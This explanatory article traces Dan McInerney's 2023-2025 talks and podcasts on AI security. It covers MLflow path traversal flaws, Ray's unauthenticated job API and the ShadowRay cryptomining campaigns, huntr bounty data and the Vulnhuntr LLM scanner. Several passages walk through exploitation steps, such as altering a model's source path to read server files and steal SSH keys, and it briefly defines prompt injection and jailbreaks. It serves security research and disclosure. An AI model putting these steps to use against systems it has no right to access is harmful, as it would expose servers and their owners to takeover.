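# Dan McInerney's talks and podcast appearances on AI security, 2023 to 2025

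## How Dan McInerney came to AI security, and his first talks in 2023

Dan McInerney is a security researcher and machine-learning engineer who led AI threat research at Protect AI, a Seattle company that sold security products for AI systems. Between 2023 and 2025, in conference talks and on the company's MLSecOps Podcast (short for machine learning security operations), he argued that attackers reach AI systems mainly through the ordinary software around the model. That software is part of the machine-learning supply chain, which consists of the outside software, datasets and model files used to build and run a machine-learning system. Much of this software is open-source code that small groups of volunteers maintain, and McInerney complained that hardly anyone had tested it for flaws.

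McInerney started out as a penetration tester, paid by organisations to break into their systems and report the weaknesses. According to SANS, a security training organisation, he spent a decade testing Fortune 500 companies and wrote open-source hacking tools that put him among the 500 most-starred Python developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. He then moved into machine learning, where he had worked as an engineer for four years when SANS published his profile. According to his biography at ROOTCON, a hacker conference in the Philippines, he had already specialised in the new machine-learning services of Google, Microsoft and Amazon while he was a senior penetration tester. He also taught at Black Hat, a large security conference.

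Protect AI launched in December 2022. McInerney was its senior security engineer by March 2023 and its lead AI threat researcher by September. Palo Alto Networks, a much larger security company, later bought Protect AI. Its threat research group, Unit 42, lists McInerney as a principal machine learning engineer since August 2025. Ian Swanson, Protect AI's former chief executive, also joined Palo Alto Networks and leads AI security there, as he discussed on the company's *Securing the AI Supply Chain*.

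Protect AI had a financial interest in McInerney's argument. The company announced its first big discovery, a pair of flaws in a tool called MLflow, in *AIØD* (short for "AI zero day"), a post that ends by offering the company's own products against such problems. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers do not yet know about or have not yet fixed. MLflow's maintainers had already fixed both flaws, so the label was exaggerated. The company also owned the podcast, and from August 2023 it ran huntr as a bug bounty (a programme that pays outside researchers for reporting security flaws) for open-source AI software. The flaws were real, since public databases list them and the maintainers patched them, but outside figures on how severe or widespread they were deserve more trust than the company's.

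### The appearances

His first podcast appearance of 2023 was as a guest on The MLSecOps Podcast's *Everything You Need to Know About Hacker Summer Camp 2023* (2023), a preview of the August week when the Black Hat and DEF CON conferences meet in Las Vegas. The programme of ROOTCON (2023) confirms his first conference talk on AI security for Protect AI. The podcast's episode list for 2025 includes an interview with the security consultant Gavin Klondike by "Dan and Marcello", the latter being Marcello Salvati, McInerney's regular co-presenter.

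| Date | Appearance | His role | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 August 2023 | MLSecOps Podcast, "Everything You Need to Know About Hacker Summer Camp 2023" | Guest, with Chloé Messdaghi; Diana Kelley hosts | Description with time stamps |
| 29 September 2023 | ROOTCON 17, "AI's Underbelly: The Zero-Day Goldmine" | Speaker | Abstract; the conference offers main-track slides and videos as a set |
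| Late 2024 | No Hat, Italy, "LLMs for Vulnerability Discovery" | Speaker, with Salvati | Video |
| 2025 | MLSecOps Podcast, "Beyond Prompt Injection" | Co-host, with Salvati | Audio, 26 minutes |
| 2025 | MLSecOps Podcast, "Autonomous Agents Beyond the Hype" | Second part of the same interview | Audio, 24 minutes |

Three other episodes from 2024 and 2025 each cover one area of his work: huntr, Vulnhuntr (a tool that uses a language model to look for flaws in code) and the machine-learning supply chain.

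The podcast also recorded an episode at Black Hat in August 2023, which PodM8, a podcast directory, dates to the 17th, but there is no good reason to count it among McInerney's appearances. The description of The MLSecOps Podcast's *Exploring AI/ML Security Risks* (2023) lists four guests, Adam Nygate, Daniel Miessler, Adam Shostack and Christina Liaghati, and identifies the interviewers only as "team members from Protect AI". Shostack + Friends' *ML Sec Ops*, on Shostack's own site, identifies his interviewer as Diana Kelley, Protect AI's chief information security officer. McInerney may have been another interviewer, but neither page shows that he was there.

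### Web hacking again

When Protect AI hired him, McInerney said in the company's *Employee Spotlight* that AI security appealed to him because it was like being "one of the first hackers in the 2000s web boom", when security was an afterthought and anyone with the time and skill to look closely could make discoveries. He wanted penetration testers to hunt for datasets and trained models as they already did for credit card numbers and financial data.

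If AI software in 2023 resembled the web of twenty years earlier, its flaws should be of familiar kinds, and people who knew web security but little mathematics should be able to find them without needing a clever attack on the model's internals.

He presented this at ROOTCON 17 in Tagaytay City on 29 September 2023, in a 45-minute slot on the main track. The abstract, which Protect AI (2023) released a week beforehand, describes an AI "goldrush" in which organisations deploy tools without adequate safeguards. It lists flaws in widely used AI tools as the talk's subject, including ten zero-days that McInerney had found himself, along with tips on where to look for bugs and how to earn money from bug bounties. So the talk was partly recruitment, one month after the company had opened huntr to AI bugs. The biography in the same release credits him with seven CVEs (numbered entries in the public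 catalogue of known software vulnerabilities) in AI tools. The release does not explain why it cites ten zero-days but only seven CVEs; some of the ten may not have had numbers yet. ROOTCON offers the slides from its main track as a single download and the videos as a YouTube playlist.

### What went wrong in MLflow

MLflow is the best case for testing the prediction because McInerney worked on it himself and so many others followed him. The data company Databricks created it in 2018 as an open-source tool for tracking machine-learning work. Training a model takes many trial runs with different settings. MLflow records the settings and results of each run and stores the files it produces, including the trained model. Teams often run MLflow as a server on a shared machine, which colleagues reach through browsers and scripts, and keep the files on that machine or in cloud storage. The journalist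 Lucian Constantin reports in *Protect AI Discovers AI Zero Day in Popular MLOps System* that seven in ten of the publicly reachable servers Protect AI reviewed used Amazon's storage service, S3.

In March 2023, McInerney pointed out in Protect AI's *Hacking AI* that MLflow came with no login and no built-in way to add one. Without exploiting any flaw, anyone who could reach the server could open a run in a browser, click on the model and download it, along with the training data if the team kept it there. He did not think a firewall solved this, because one successful phishing email puts an attacker inside the network.

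His main find went further. CVE-2023-1177 is a path traversal flaw, meaning that it lets a request reach files outside the folder that should confine it. MLflow's developers knew about this danger. The documented request for downloading a file had a check against it, and Protect AI's researchers tried for some time to get round that check and failed. The way in was next door, and Protect AI's *Hacking AI* (2023), a second post under the same title, retraces how they found it with a proxy, a program that displays the traffic between browser and server and lets the user alter it:

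1. A button for registering a model sent the server a "source", the location of the model's files. The web page never displayed this value, but anyone with a proxy could change it, and the server accepted the change.
2. Viewing the registered model then triggered an error from a different download request, one missing from MLflow's documentation.
3. This second request took a plain file name and looked for it in the source folder. It had no check, since a plain file name cannot climb out of a folder.
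4. The attacker, though, had chosen the folder. Any file on the machine was within reach if the account running MLflow had permission to read it.

An attacker who can read a server's files may be able to take over the machine, depending on what people have stored there. A standard file on Linux systems lists every user and home folder, so the attacker doesn't need to know the machine beforehand. Home folders often hold SSH keys, small files that let their owner log in from elsewhere without a password. With a stolen key, the attacker can log in and run any program that user could run. The result is the same as from remote code execution, a flaw that lets an attacker run programs on someone else's machine over a network. A server that keeps its models in S3 probably also stores Amazon credentials, which can give access to the rest of the company's cloud account, depending on their permissions.

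McInerney overstated the risk when he told Constantin, "Basically, every organization that uses this tool is at risk." According to the advisory in GitLab's vulnerability database, the flaw affected only people who ran their own MLflow server, in a version older than 2.2.1, without restricting who could send it requests. The managed versions from Databricks and Microsoft's Azure were never vulnerable. Many people still met those conditions. Protect AI counted 867 servers open to the whole internet when it published the flaw and more than 1,000 by June, and these counts would not include servers on internal networks.

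### Who found which flaws

Constantin credits CVE-2023-1177 to McInerney by name. Protect AI's posts credit the company, but the write-up shows file paths from an account called "danmcinerney" and gives his email address, so the attribution seems reliable. A companion flaw, CVE-2023-1176, is credited only to the company. It was much less serious, as GitLab's entry describes only a way to learn whether a given file exists, without reading it.

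SecurityWeek's *Over a Dozen Exploitable Vulnerabilities Found in AI/ML Tools* includes CVE-2023-1177 in a list of flaws that huntr members had found since August 2023. But OSV's *CVE-2023-1177* (2023), an entry in a public vulnerability database, dates from 24 March, so the flaw must have been found earlier. The entry links to a report on huntr.dev, the bug bounty site that Protect AI later bought, which probably explains the error.

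Other people soon got around the fix, as McInerney described in June in his follow-up post, Protect AI's *Hacking AI* (2023). Four days after the flaw became public, a huntr.dev user noticed that the new check looked for only one spelling of forbidden locations, so adding a redundant dot, which the computer ignores when it opens the file, bypassed it. In April a GitHub user found a second bypass, which gave access to the remote file store. MLflow's maintainers fixed both quickly, and McInerney praised them for it, which doesn't quite fit the picture of a field where security is an afterthought. But path traversal flaws kept appearing. Tenable's *CVE-2023-2356* (2023) and Tenable's *CVE-2023-3765* (2023) record two more cases reported through huntr.dev that spring and summer.

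By November, huntr members had moved from finding ways to read files to finding ways to write them. Protect AI (2023) explained in that month's report that an attacker who can overwrite files on a server can add his own login key instead of having to find someone else's. In January, Protect AI (2024) reported another batch of vulnerabilities, all of which MLflow had fixed by version 2.9.2. AhnLab's *MLflow and ClearML Platform Security Update Advisories* and BeyondMachines' *Four maximum severity issues reported in MLflow* give CVE numbers for this batch.

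Severity scores for these flaws run from 0 to 10 and depend partly on who assigns them. Tenable gives CVE-2023-2356 a 7.5, counting only the loss of secrecy. OSV gives CVE-2023-1177 a 9.8, counting loss of control over the machine as well, presumably because of the stolen keys. Both are path traversal flaws that expose files, so much of the gap depends on whether the scorer counts what an attacker could do with those files. Press coverage of Protect AI's reports tends to use the highest scores available. SecurityWeek gives a 10 to two flaws that OpenCVE's *CVE-2023-6018* (2023) and *CVE-2023-6015* (2023) score at 9.8 and 7.5. OpenCVE marks neither as a known exploited vulnerability, the official US label for flaws with confirmed attacks, though attacks can go unnoticed.

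| CVE | What it let an attacker do | Reported by | Severity, and version with the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2023-1177 | Read files on the server | McInerney | 10 (Constantin) or 9.8 (OSV); 2.2.1 |
| CVE-2023-1176 | Learn whether a file exists | Protect AI | 2.2.2 |
| CVE-2023-2356 | Read files by path traversal | A huntr.dev user | 7.5 (Tenable); 2.3.1 |
| CVE-2023-3765 | Reach files by path traversal | A huntr.dev user | 10 (Tenable); 2.5.0 |
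| CVE-2023-6014 | Create an account without permission | huntr members | Critical (SecurityWeek) |
| CVE-2023-6015 | Place files on the server | huntr members | 10 (SecurityWeek) or 7.5 (OpenCVE) |
| CVE-2023-6018 | Overwrite files without logging in | huntr members | 10 (SecurityWeek) or 9.8 (OpenCVE) |
| CVE-2023-6709 | Run code hidden in a page template | huntr members | 2.9.2 |
| CVE-2023-6831 | Abuse file deletion to reach other folders | huntr members | 10 (BeyondMachines); 2.9.2 |
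| CVE-2023-6977 | Read files by evading a path check | huntr members | 2.9.2 |
| CVE-2024-0520 | Overwrite files through a malicious data source | huntr members | 10 (BeyondMachines); 2.9.2 |

Nearly everything in the table is a kind of mistake that web developers had been making for decades, much as one would expect from McInerney's comparison. The length of the list is harder to interpret. BeyondMachines took the January report to mean that MLflow was the most vulnerable open-source machine-learning framework, but MLflow was also the one with a published description of its weak spot and a company paying people to find more vulnerabilities. In his June post, McInerney gave a simpler explanation for the first wave of reports, which was that other people examined that part of the code because Protect AI had drawn attention to it.

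## Early 2024: the case for securing the servers around the model

McInerney said that by early 2024, companies that called Protect AI usually asked first what would happen if they put a language model on their network, often to replace customer service staff. They were worried about prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in the model's input that makes it follow the attacker's instructions. McInerney explained why he thought the danger lay elsewhere in *AI Threat Research*, an episode of the MLSecOps Podcast about huntr. Charlie McCarthy interviewed him together with Marcello Salvati and huntr's community manager, Madison Vorbrich. They probably recorded it around March 2024, since McInerney mentioned that Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus had just come out.

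### Why he expected break-ins through the API

McInerney thought prompt injection gets the most press because it is new, but "you're not going to get your network hacked through your LLM." Salvati added that it could happen if you had really messed up somewhere.

Customers can't use a model until the company puts it behind an API (application programming interface), the part of a server that takes requests from other programs and sends back answers. An API has the usual flaws of web software, and McInerney expected attackers to target them. His example was a flaw Salvati had found in FastAPI, a toolkit for building APIs, that let an attacker stop a server from responding. McInerney said that "API security is AI security essentially at this point." Salvati agreed "to an extent".

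McInerney also pointed out that the bug bounty for ChatGPT excluded prompt injection and jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to break its rules), so hunters were limited to the API and the website. This is weak evidence for his claim, since a company might exclude jailbreaks because no single patch can fix them. His claim also applies better to a chatbot that only answers questions than to a model that can operate other software, a difference that mattered more by 2025.

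The other half of his argument was about how untested software gets onto a company's network. After ChatGPT came out, he said, chief executives wanted to use it for everything. Developers published side projects that had helped them at work, and other people installed them, although no professional had tested the code. Machine-learning engineers need many small tools like these to work fast, so they install them on internal machines and cloud servers until the company no longer knows what it is running. Their training doesn't help, because most of the AI engineers McInerney had met had studied machine learning or statistics and stayed in that field, whereas people elsewhere in the software industry often move between programming, system administration and security.

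He didn't blame developers for shipping without tests. A company that stops to secure its product may lose the market to one that doesn't, and he accepted speed as a necessary part of any new technology. But the people who install the software bear much of the risk.

Machine-learning software also handles an unusually large number of files. An ordinary web application might accept a picture and store it somewhere safe. A machine-learning server may have to accept huge amounts of data from a remote user, train a model on it and return the results, which gives an attacker more chances to overwrite a file or upload a malicious one. Protect AI had described such a case in November 2023. H2O-3, a tool that trains models automatically on the data users upload, also accepted finished models written in Java and ran the code inside them, so an attacker could upload a model containing malicious code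 and take over the server.

Salvati agreed with most of this but worried more about the supply chain, because a company can control its own environment perfectly and still install a compromised component from outside. He thought most AI security problems were the same ones the industry had faced for 20 years. The difference, in his view, was that companies intend to expose AI systems widely to the public and will connect them to more and more things, eventually perhaps to surgical robots.

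Data from huntr supports their claims about the kinds of flaws. *Towards Understanding Bug Bounties for AI/ML Open-Source Vulnerabilities in GitHub Repositories* (Ayala and Garcia, 2025), a poster for an IEEE security conference, sorted the platform's AI reports by type. Path traversal, the type McInerney had found in MLflow, was the most common at 11.3%. Next came faulty access control, denial of service, command injection and stored cross-site scripting (planting a script in a page that other users will open). All of these are familiar from ordinary web software. But the figures can't show whether models are easier to attack than servers. McInerney said in the episode that huntr had no bounties on models themselves, so its members had little reason to look for flaws in them.

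### A penetration test from the engineer's laptop

McInerney's remedy was a penetration test that starts inside the company. The tester gets a machine-learning engineer's standard laptop, connected to the engineers' part of the network, and goes as far as possible from there. He expected the tester to find untested web servers that engineers had set up for convenience, as he had seen several times. A flaw in one of them might let the tester read files and then move on to other departments, such as accounting. To avoid slowing the engineers down, he would give them a week to install everything they needed, then test it all and decide what they could keep.

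He distinguished this network test from what people had begun to call a model penetration test, in which software feeds a model many inputs to check for jailbreaks and prompt injection. He thought companies should probably do both, but that the network test would have far more impact. He had been a penetration tester and admitted, "We may be biased here".

The advice is sound even if he was wrong about where attackers get in. The tester starts from the inside, so the test shows how much damage an intruder could do after any break-in, whether through a chatbot, a phishing email or a stolen laptop.

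Salvati, who had also worked in defence, recommended "zero trust", a design in which every user and machine must prove its identity even inside the company network. But he said organisations rarely know what is running on their laptops, let alone have the means to rebuild a whole network.

### From a report to a CVE

The episode was also an advertisement for huntr, and both men told listeners that they needed to know hardly any machine learning to take part. Salvati estimated that 99% of what huntr covered was traditional network services and web applications. McInerney took 30 seconds to summarize the necessary background, explaining that you create a model in a library such as TensorFlow, train it on data, and then give it new data to get predictions, such as house prices. All these steps move files around, so uploads and downloads are a good place for a hunter to look.

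He recommended that beginners start with huntr's Hacktivity page, which lists published reports of attacks that worked. Textbook lists give them hundreds of variants of one attack, and they can't tell which work in practice. Next, they should choose a project with a web interface and run an automated scanner over its code. He suggested Snyk and cautioned that 99% of its findings are only warnings, though a cluster of them can show where to look. They should then scan the running application with Burp Suite, a tool for testing websites, and do a lot of reading. Every project on huntr is open source, so a hunter who sees something odd can look up the code, which many other bounties don't allow. He said beginners could leave memory errors deep inside TensorFlow until later.

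Together with Ayala and Garcia's description of the platform, the episode shows how a report becomes a CVE:

1. The hunter logs in with a GitHub account, picks one of the hundred or so listed projects and submits a report, ideally with a working demonstration and a patch.
2. Salvati or McInerney reads it first and checks whether it holds up.
3. A maintainer of the project or an administrator confirms the flaw, and huntr pays the hunter. If the hunter didn't supply a fix, huntr also pays the maintainer for writing one.
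4. If the finding is good enough, huntr publishes a CVE.

McInerney said a CVE looks "phenomenal" on a hunter's résumé, especially alongside a patch. He told security chiefs to watch Hacktivity for tools their own company uses, since they might learn of a flaw there before their scanners detect it. Ayala and Garcia's data supports this advice. Of the AI flaws they studied that had CVE numbers, 44.4% were missing from the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), the US government's catalogue. They say this is partly because NIST, the agency that runs the database, stopped taking in new entries for a time in 2024.

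### How many flaws get fixed

McInerney said of the flaws reported through huntr that "we find pretty much all of them get fixed," although maintainers have no legal duty to fix them. But Ayala and Garcia, whose data is the best available, found that 49.5% of the AI vulnerabilities with an assigned severity remained unfixed after disclosure. Maintainers had fixed 99.7% of the flaws reported through the same platform in other open-source software.

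They scraped a sample of 6,427 reports from huntr's website. For AI software, they took up to 100 of the most recent reports on each project, covering 30 September 2023 to 25 February 2025. The other reports date from September 2021 to September 2023, mostly before huntr switched to AI. They also collected reports that reviewers had rejected or not yet decided on, but the fix rate for AI covers only flaws with a severity rating.

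The comparison with other software is shaky because the two groups come from different periods. Maintainers had had at least 17 months to fix each of the older flaws, while some of the AI flaws had only just become public. huntr may also have changed its rules on publication. Reviews of AI reports took 85.7 days on average, and 81.5% ended between one and three months after submission, with hardly any sooner. This looks more like the effect of a 90-day deadline than of maintainers working at their own pace. If huntr publishes reports at a deadline whether or not a fix exists, it will publish more unfixed flaws than if it waits for patches. Ayala and Garcia read the low fix rate as a sign that AI flaws are hard to patch, but they didn't test that explanation against these others.

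Still, a fix rate of 50.5% is far below "pretty much all". McInerney may have been thinking of the well-known projects he worked on himself. MLflow's maintainers did fix their flaws quickly, and when Protect AI released a set of testing tools for several other popular AI programs, it thanked the maintainers for their speed. He also spoke almost a year before the data ends, so the rate may have been higher then.

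Maintainers don't always agree that a reported flaw is a flaw. Ayala and Garcia found that AI reports were more likely than others to be marked "informative" or "not applicable". Something similar happened when McInerney's team reported a problem in Ray, which attackers went on to exploit for years.

### An afternoon with Ray

Ray is an open-source program that spreads computing jobs across a cluster of connected machines. AI developers use it because the largest models don't fit on one machine. Anyscale, the company behind Ray, says Uber, Amazon and OpenAI use it.

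In 2023 the security researcher Sierra Haex contacted Protect AI's research team, and she and McInerney spent an afternoon testing Ray. According to Protect AI's *ShadowRay*, they found several serious flaws in less than an hour. The company credits Haex with the key finding, that Ray allowed remote code execution without authentication. Ray's job API runs programs that users submit to the cluster. It never checked who the user was, so anyone who could reach it over the network could run programs directly, without the kind of indirect method needed to attack MLflow.

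Protect AI says the flaws were first discovered on huntr, but others had also been examining Ray. Dark Reading's *Critical Vulns Found in Ray Open Source Framework for AI/ML Workloads* lists CVE-2023-48022, the entry for the job API, as one of three flaws that the security firm Bishop Fox reported to Anyscale. Oligo Security, which later discovered the attacks, credits Bishop Fox, Haex and Protect AI, and notes that some of the reports came in at the same time.

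Ray's maintainers classed Haex and McInerney's findings as informational. Protect AI says it held back from issuing CVEs for all of them out of respect for the maintainers' wishes, but five Ray flaws received CVE numbers anyway. On 30 November 2023, Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) announced that four of the five were fixed and that the missing login was neither a vulnerability nor a bug. It argued that Ray's whole purpose is to run other people's code on request. Anyone who can reach the dashboard (the web page for controlling a cluster) is meant to be able to run code, so security has to come from keeping untrusted machines off the network. Anyscale had considered adding a login but feared that users would rely on it too much. It conceded that "reasonable minds can differ" and promised to add a login in a future release as an extra layer of protection.

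The argument is consistent, but it requires every user to set up the network correctly. Oligo Security found that Ray's official guide for Kubernetes, a common system for running software on clusters, encouraged people to expose the dashboard on all network connections. Industry experts told Oligo they had never heard of the job API. McInerney's warning about phishing and MLflow also applies, since a firewall doesn't stop an intruder who is already inside.

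Protect AI responded to the dispute by publishing ai-exploits, a free collection of tools for testing AI software. Some of the tools scan a network for vulnerable programs, and others attack those programs to show the possible damage. The company said many professional scanners couldn't detect these flaws. Kali Linux Tutorials' *AI Exploits* reproduces the collection's introduction, which makes McInerney's case a little more mildly than he did on the podcast, describing the AI world's security problem as "not just in the inputs given to LLMs".

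### ShadowRay and after

On 26 March 2024, Oligo Security announced that attackers were using CVE-2023-48022 to take over Ray clusters, in a campaign it named ShadowRay. The earliest sign of an attack that Oligo found dates from 5 September 2023, more than two months before the CVE was published, so the public dispute can't have given the attackers the idea. The dispute may have helped them afterwards, because the CVE catalogue marked the entry "disputed" after Anyscale contested it, and many scanners skip disputed entries. Google's database of open-source vulnerabilities didn't contain the vulnerability.

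The attackers mainly wanted computing power, and they used the AI clusters' expensive graphics processors (GPUs) to mine cryptocurrency. They also stole password hashes, the scrambled form in which a system stores its passwords. Oligo found database logins, SSH keys and access tokens for OpenAI, Stripe and Slack exposed on the machines, though it didn't show that the attackers had used all of these. The attackers could also have tampered with models during training. None of this involved prompt injection, and it fits McInerney's prediction very well. A tester with an engineer's laptop could have found the open job API on an internal network without special skill.

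Oligo's figures call for some caution because it sells protection against such attacks. It reported both thousands of compromised servers and hundreds of compromised clusters, which can both be true because a cluster contains many machines. Its estimate of almost a billion dollars is the value of the machines and computing power that might have been affected, not losses.

Anyscale replied that the clusters were "misconfigured" and released a tool that checks whether a cluster's ports (its network entry points) are open to the outside. It warned that a clean result did not guarantee that the ports were closed.

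*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025), a second report from Oligo, published in November 2025, described a new campaign by different attackers through the same API. The campaign may have begun as early as September 2024. The attackers used Ray's own scheduling functions to spread their mining software to every machine in a cluster, and limited it to about 60% of the processing power so that the owners wouldn't notice. They distributed the software through the code-sharing site GitLab, moved to GitHub when GitLab removed their account, and set up a new GitHub page the same day they lost the first. Much of their code looked as if a language model had written it. Lumelsky and Elbaz counted more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, up from a few thousand at the time of the first report. They had confirmed only some of these as vulnerable or compromised, and others were decoys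 that security researchers had set up to attract attackers.

Ray got its first built-in login that same month, almost two years after Anyscale promised one. In *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*, Saglam (2025) wrote for Anyscale that the login would be on unless users opted out. But the security company VulnCheck found that version 2.52.0 came with it switched off.

In August 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency gave federal agencies three days to patch another Ray flaw, CVE-2025-62593, because attackers were exploiting it. The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch after a flaw in the Ray AI* notes that this was separate from the ShadowRay flaw. Saglam's *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing* (2026) explains that if a developer running Ray on a laptop opened a malicious web page in Firefox or Safari, the page could send commands to Ray. Version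 2.52.0 had already fixed this. The flaw is a problem for Anyscale's original position because the developer's own browser sent the commands from inside the network, so the attacker didn't need access to it.

Ray 2.59, released in October 2026, turned the login on by default for most single-machine clusters. According to Ray's documentation, this default applies to all clusters from version 2.61. Anyscale still says a login is no substitute for a controlled network, and NVD's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail* (2023) still carries the label "Disputed".

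## Late 2024: using a language model to find unknown flaws

McInerney had told beginners on the podcast that 99% of a scanner's findings are only warnings. In October 2024, he and Salvati released Vulnhuntr, a free tool meant to do better. It uses a language model to search Python programs for flaws that an attacker could exploit over a network. They presented it that autumn at No Hat, a security conference in Italy, and again in 2025 at Wild West Hackin' Fest in the United States. The abstracts in No Hat's *LLMs for Vulnerability Discovery* (2024) and Wild West Hackin' Fest's *LLMs for Vulnerability Discovery* (2025) are nearly identical. In both, the speakers promise to cover the failures as well as the successes and concede that language models had so far had "extremely mixed results" at this job. This was a common view at the time, and Schneier on Security's *AIs Discovering Vulnerabilities*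 also described AIs as not very good at it yet but improving.

Madison Vorbrich interviewed both men about Vulnhuntr in *AI Security*, an episode of The MLSecOps Podcast that also covered huntr's new bounties for flaws in model files. They discussed how developers as well as security teams could use the tool, and how it differs from older forms of static analysis (searching source code for flaws without running it).

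Older tools depend on hand-written rules, so they miss whatever the rules leave out. *Finding Vulnerabilities via LLM-Augmented Semantics-Aware Type-Checking* (Wang, Xu and Asokan, 2026) gives the example of a popular Python function that converts documents to text. It is clear from the function's definition that it opens a file, but CodeQL and Bandit, two widely used scanners, don't recognise this, so they miss path traversal flaws that involve it. A language model can often work out what an unfamiliar function does from its name.

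### Following the input

Many flaws in web software arise when text from an untrusted user passes through several functions, often in different files, and reaches an operation that can do damage, such as opening a file. To judge whether there is a flaw, a reviewer needs to see this whole "call chain", including any checks along the way.

McInerney explained in Help Net Security's *Vulnhuntr* why he couldn't simply give the model the entire program. The context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) was too small, and irrelevant code made the model more likely to miss real flaws or invent false ones. He and Salvati therefore built an engine that supplies only the code on the chain. Based on his account and the documentation in Protect AI's *Vulnhuntr*, a scan works as follows:

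1. The model summarises the project's README, the developers' introduction to their software. Vulnhuntr includes this summary in its standing instructions to the model.
2. Vulnhuntr looks for files that handle input from outside, such as web requests. The user can also choose a file.
3. The model reads one of these files in full and lists the flaws it suspects.
4. For each type of flaw on the list, Vulnhuntr sends a second prompt written for that type. The model can reply with the names of functions, classes or variables it needs to see from other files.
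5. Vulnhuntr finds that code and adds it to the prompt. The model analyses everything again and can request more, until it has the whole chain from the user's input to the operation at the end.
6. The model returns a report in a fixed format, with its reasoning, an analysis, a demonstration attack, the type of flaw and a confidence score out of 10.

Protect AI advises users to investigate findings that score 7 and to treat those that score 8 or more as very likely real. Findings with lower scores are unlikely to be flaws. McInerney later called Vulnhuntr "basically one of the first LLM agents" because the model selects what to read next, though the only action it could take was to look up more code.

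McInerney demonstrated the process in a guide for huntr, using an old version of gpt_academic, a popular open-source program for academic work with language models. He searched the project for web-server code, found two files that probably received outside input, and ran Vulnhuntr on one of them. The model found that users could request a file by giving its path. It traced the path into two functions that were supposed to check it, and reported that an attacker could read files on the server outside the intended folder. It gave the finding a 9 and wrote a request to demonstrate the flaw. He sent the request to the program, and it worked.

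The model's explanation was worse than its finding. It attributed the flaw to the server simplifying the path before checking it, which is normally the right order. Its demonstration also relied on the path still beginning with a permitted folder after the server simplified it, which it wouldn't. More likely, the server only compared the path with a few forbidden folders and never checked that the path stayed inside the project.

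### More than a dozen zero-days

Protect AI said Vulnhuntr found more than a dozen zero-days within a few hours of running, according to Cyber Security News' *New AI Tool to Discover 0-Days at Large Scale*. The tool covers seven types of flaw, and its documentation lists a sample of eight affected projects.

| Type of flaw | What it lets an attacker do | Projects in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Local file inclusion | Read files on the server | gpt_academic |
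| Arbitrary file overwrite | Replace files on the server | gpt-researcher, Letta |
| Remote code execution | Run programs on the server | Langflow, Ragflow |
| Cross-site scripting | Run a script in another user's browser | gpt_academic, ComfyUI |
| SQL injection | Change the commands a program sends to its database | None |
| Server-side request forgery | Make the server send requests to addresses the attacker chooses | FastChat, LLaVA |
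| Insecure direct object reference | Reach another user's data by changing an identifier | Langflow |

All eight are AI projects, and their flaws are the ordinary web flaws McInerney had predicted in the software around models. This supports his argument only modestly, because he and Salvati chose the projects and Vulnhuntr can't look for any other kind of flaw.

The documentation also advertises the "World's first autonomous AI-discovered 0day vulnerabilities", which is doubtful. Karger (2024), in *Autonomous Discovery of Critical Zero-Days*, reported that a tool from the rival company ZeroPath had been finding zero-days since July 2024, some of them in projects owned by Netflix and Salesforce. The report came out on 29 October, about a week after the first press reports on Vulnhuntr, so Protect AI may have been the first to publish such a discovery but not the first to make one. "Autonomous"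 also overstates what Vulnhuntr does, since its users have to confirm each finding by hand.

### The lessons of the talk

Dave Aitel, a security researcher, enjoyed the No Hat talk more than any other he had seen from the conference. He summarised the talk's lessons and added some objections in *Hacking the Edges of Knowledge* (Aitel, 2024), a post to the Dailydave mailing list.

McInerney and Salvati had found models unreliable on broad tasks, so they used narrow tasks and required answers in a fixed structure. Aitel took this to mean that the simple tests of models' flaw-finding ability that others were publishing were probably not useful. The speakers also recommended giving the model small, relevant pieces of code, and Aitel agreed that this matters even with a huge context window. Protect AI expected larger windows to make this kind of retrieval less necessary, but thought that focusing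 on the call chain would still reduce errors.

Later results support them on this point. *AgenticVulHunter* (2026) compares several tools on a benchmark for security reviews of code changes. An earlier agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and could explore the project, scored 17.5% on the strictest measure. The newer Claude 4.5, without an agent's ability to look things up, scored 6.9% and produced three times as many comments.

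To find the right code, the two men had tried retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a collection for passages that resemble a query and adds them to the model's prompt. According to GBHackers' *New AI Tool To Discover 0-Days At Large Scale*, this was inaccurate because function names are ambiguous. A large project may have several functions called "load", and a search for similar text doesn't identify which one a particular line uses. They solved this by having the model supply the function's name and the exact line of code that calls it. Vulnhuntr then locates the definition with Jedi, a library that code editors use for autocompletion.

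Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on specialised examples, also did poorly. Models trained on vulnerable code became oversensitive, reported many flaws that weren't real and struggled with flaws spread over several files. Aitel was glad to know that others had trouble with both techniques, since most people would have expected a tool like this to rely on them.

According to Aitel's summary of the talk and GBHackers' summary of the announcement, neither RAG nor fine-tuning worked well. *Researchers Debut AI Tool That Helps Detect Zero-Days* (Asokan, 2024) instead reported that Vulnhuntr used RAG and that Protect AI had fine-tuned it on code from before and after security patches. This is probably a misunderstanding of the failed experiments.

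The verdict on fine-tuning may not hold for newer training methods. *Teaching LLMs to Retrieve*, by Team Atlanta from DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge (a US government competition), describes training a model to choose which pieces of code to fetch, rewarding it when its choices led to a working patch. The task was repairing known flaws, but choosing what to read is much the same problem in Vulnhuntr.

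Aitel disagreed with McInerney and Salvati mainly about prompt engineering, the careful wording and arrangement of instructions, which they considered essential. They marked the parts of each prompt with XML tags, told the model to reason in steps and wrote the beginning of its answer. In Aitel's experience, prompt engineering matters less as models get larger and better, and it makes models harder to compare. He also had a smaller objection about code parsing. The speakers suggested that a rewrite of the tool should use Tree-sitter, a parser that would let it handle C and C++. For Python, Aitel would have used a plugin for a code editor, which also provides a debugger.

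The speakers had also been impressed by how well models found ways around security checks and traced flaws that involved several steps. Aitel thought researchers still had much to learn about how models do this and what their limits are.

### How often it was right

Wang and colleagues tested Vulnhuntr against CodeQL, Bandit and their own tool, PySeType, which also uses a language model. They ran each tool on 80 flaws patched between 2016 and 2018 and on nine CVEs from 2024 and 2025. Precision is the share of a tool's alerts that are correct, and recall is the share of the real flaws it finds.

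| Tool | Precision, older flaws | Recall, older flaws | Precision, recent flaws | Recall, recent flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnhuntr | 52% | 45% | 67% | 44% |
| CodeQL | 67% | 39% | 67% | 22% |
| Bandit | 75% | 84% | 75% | 33% |
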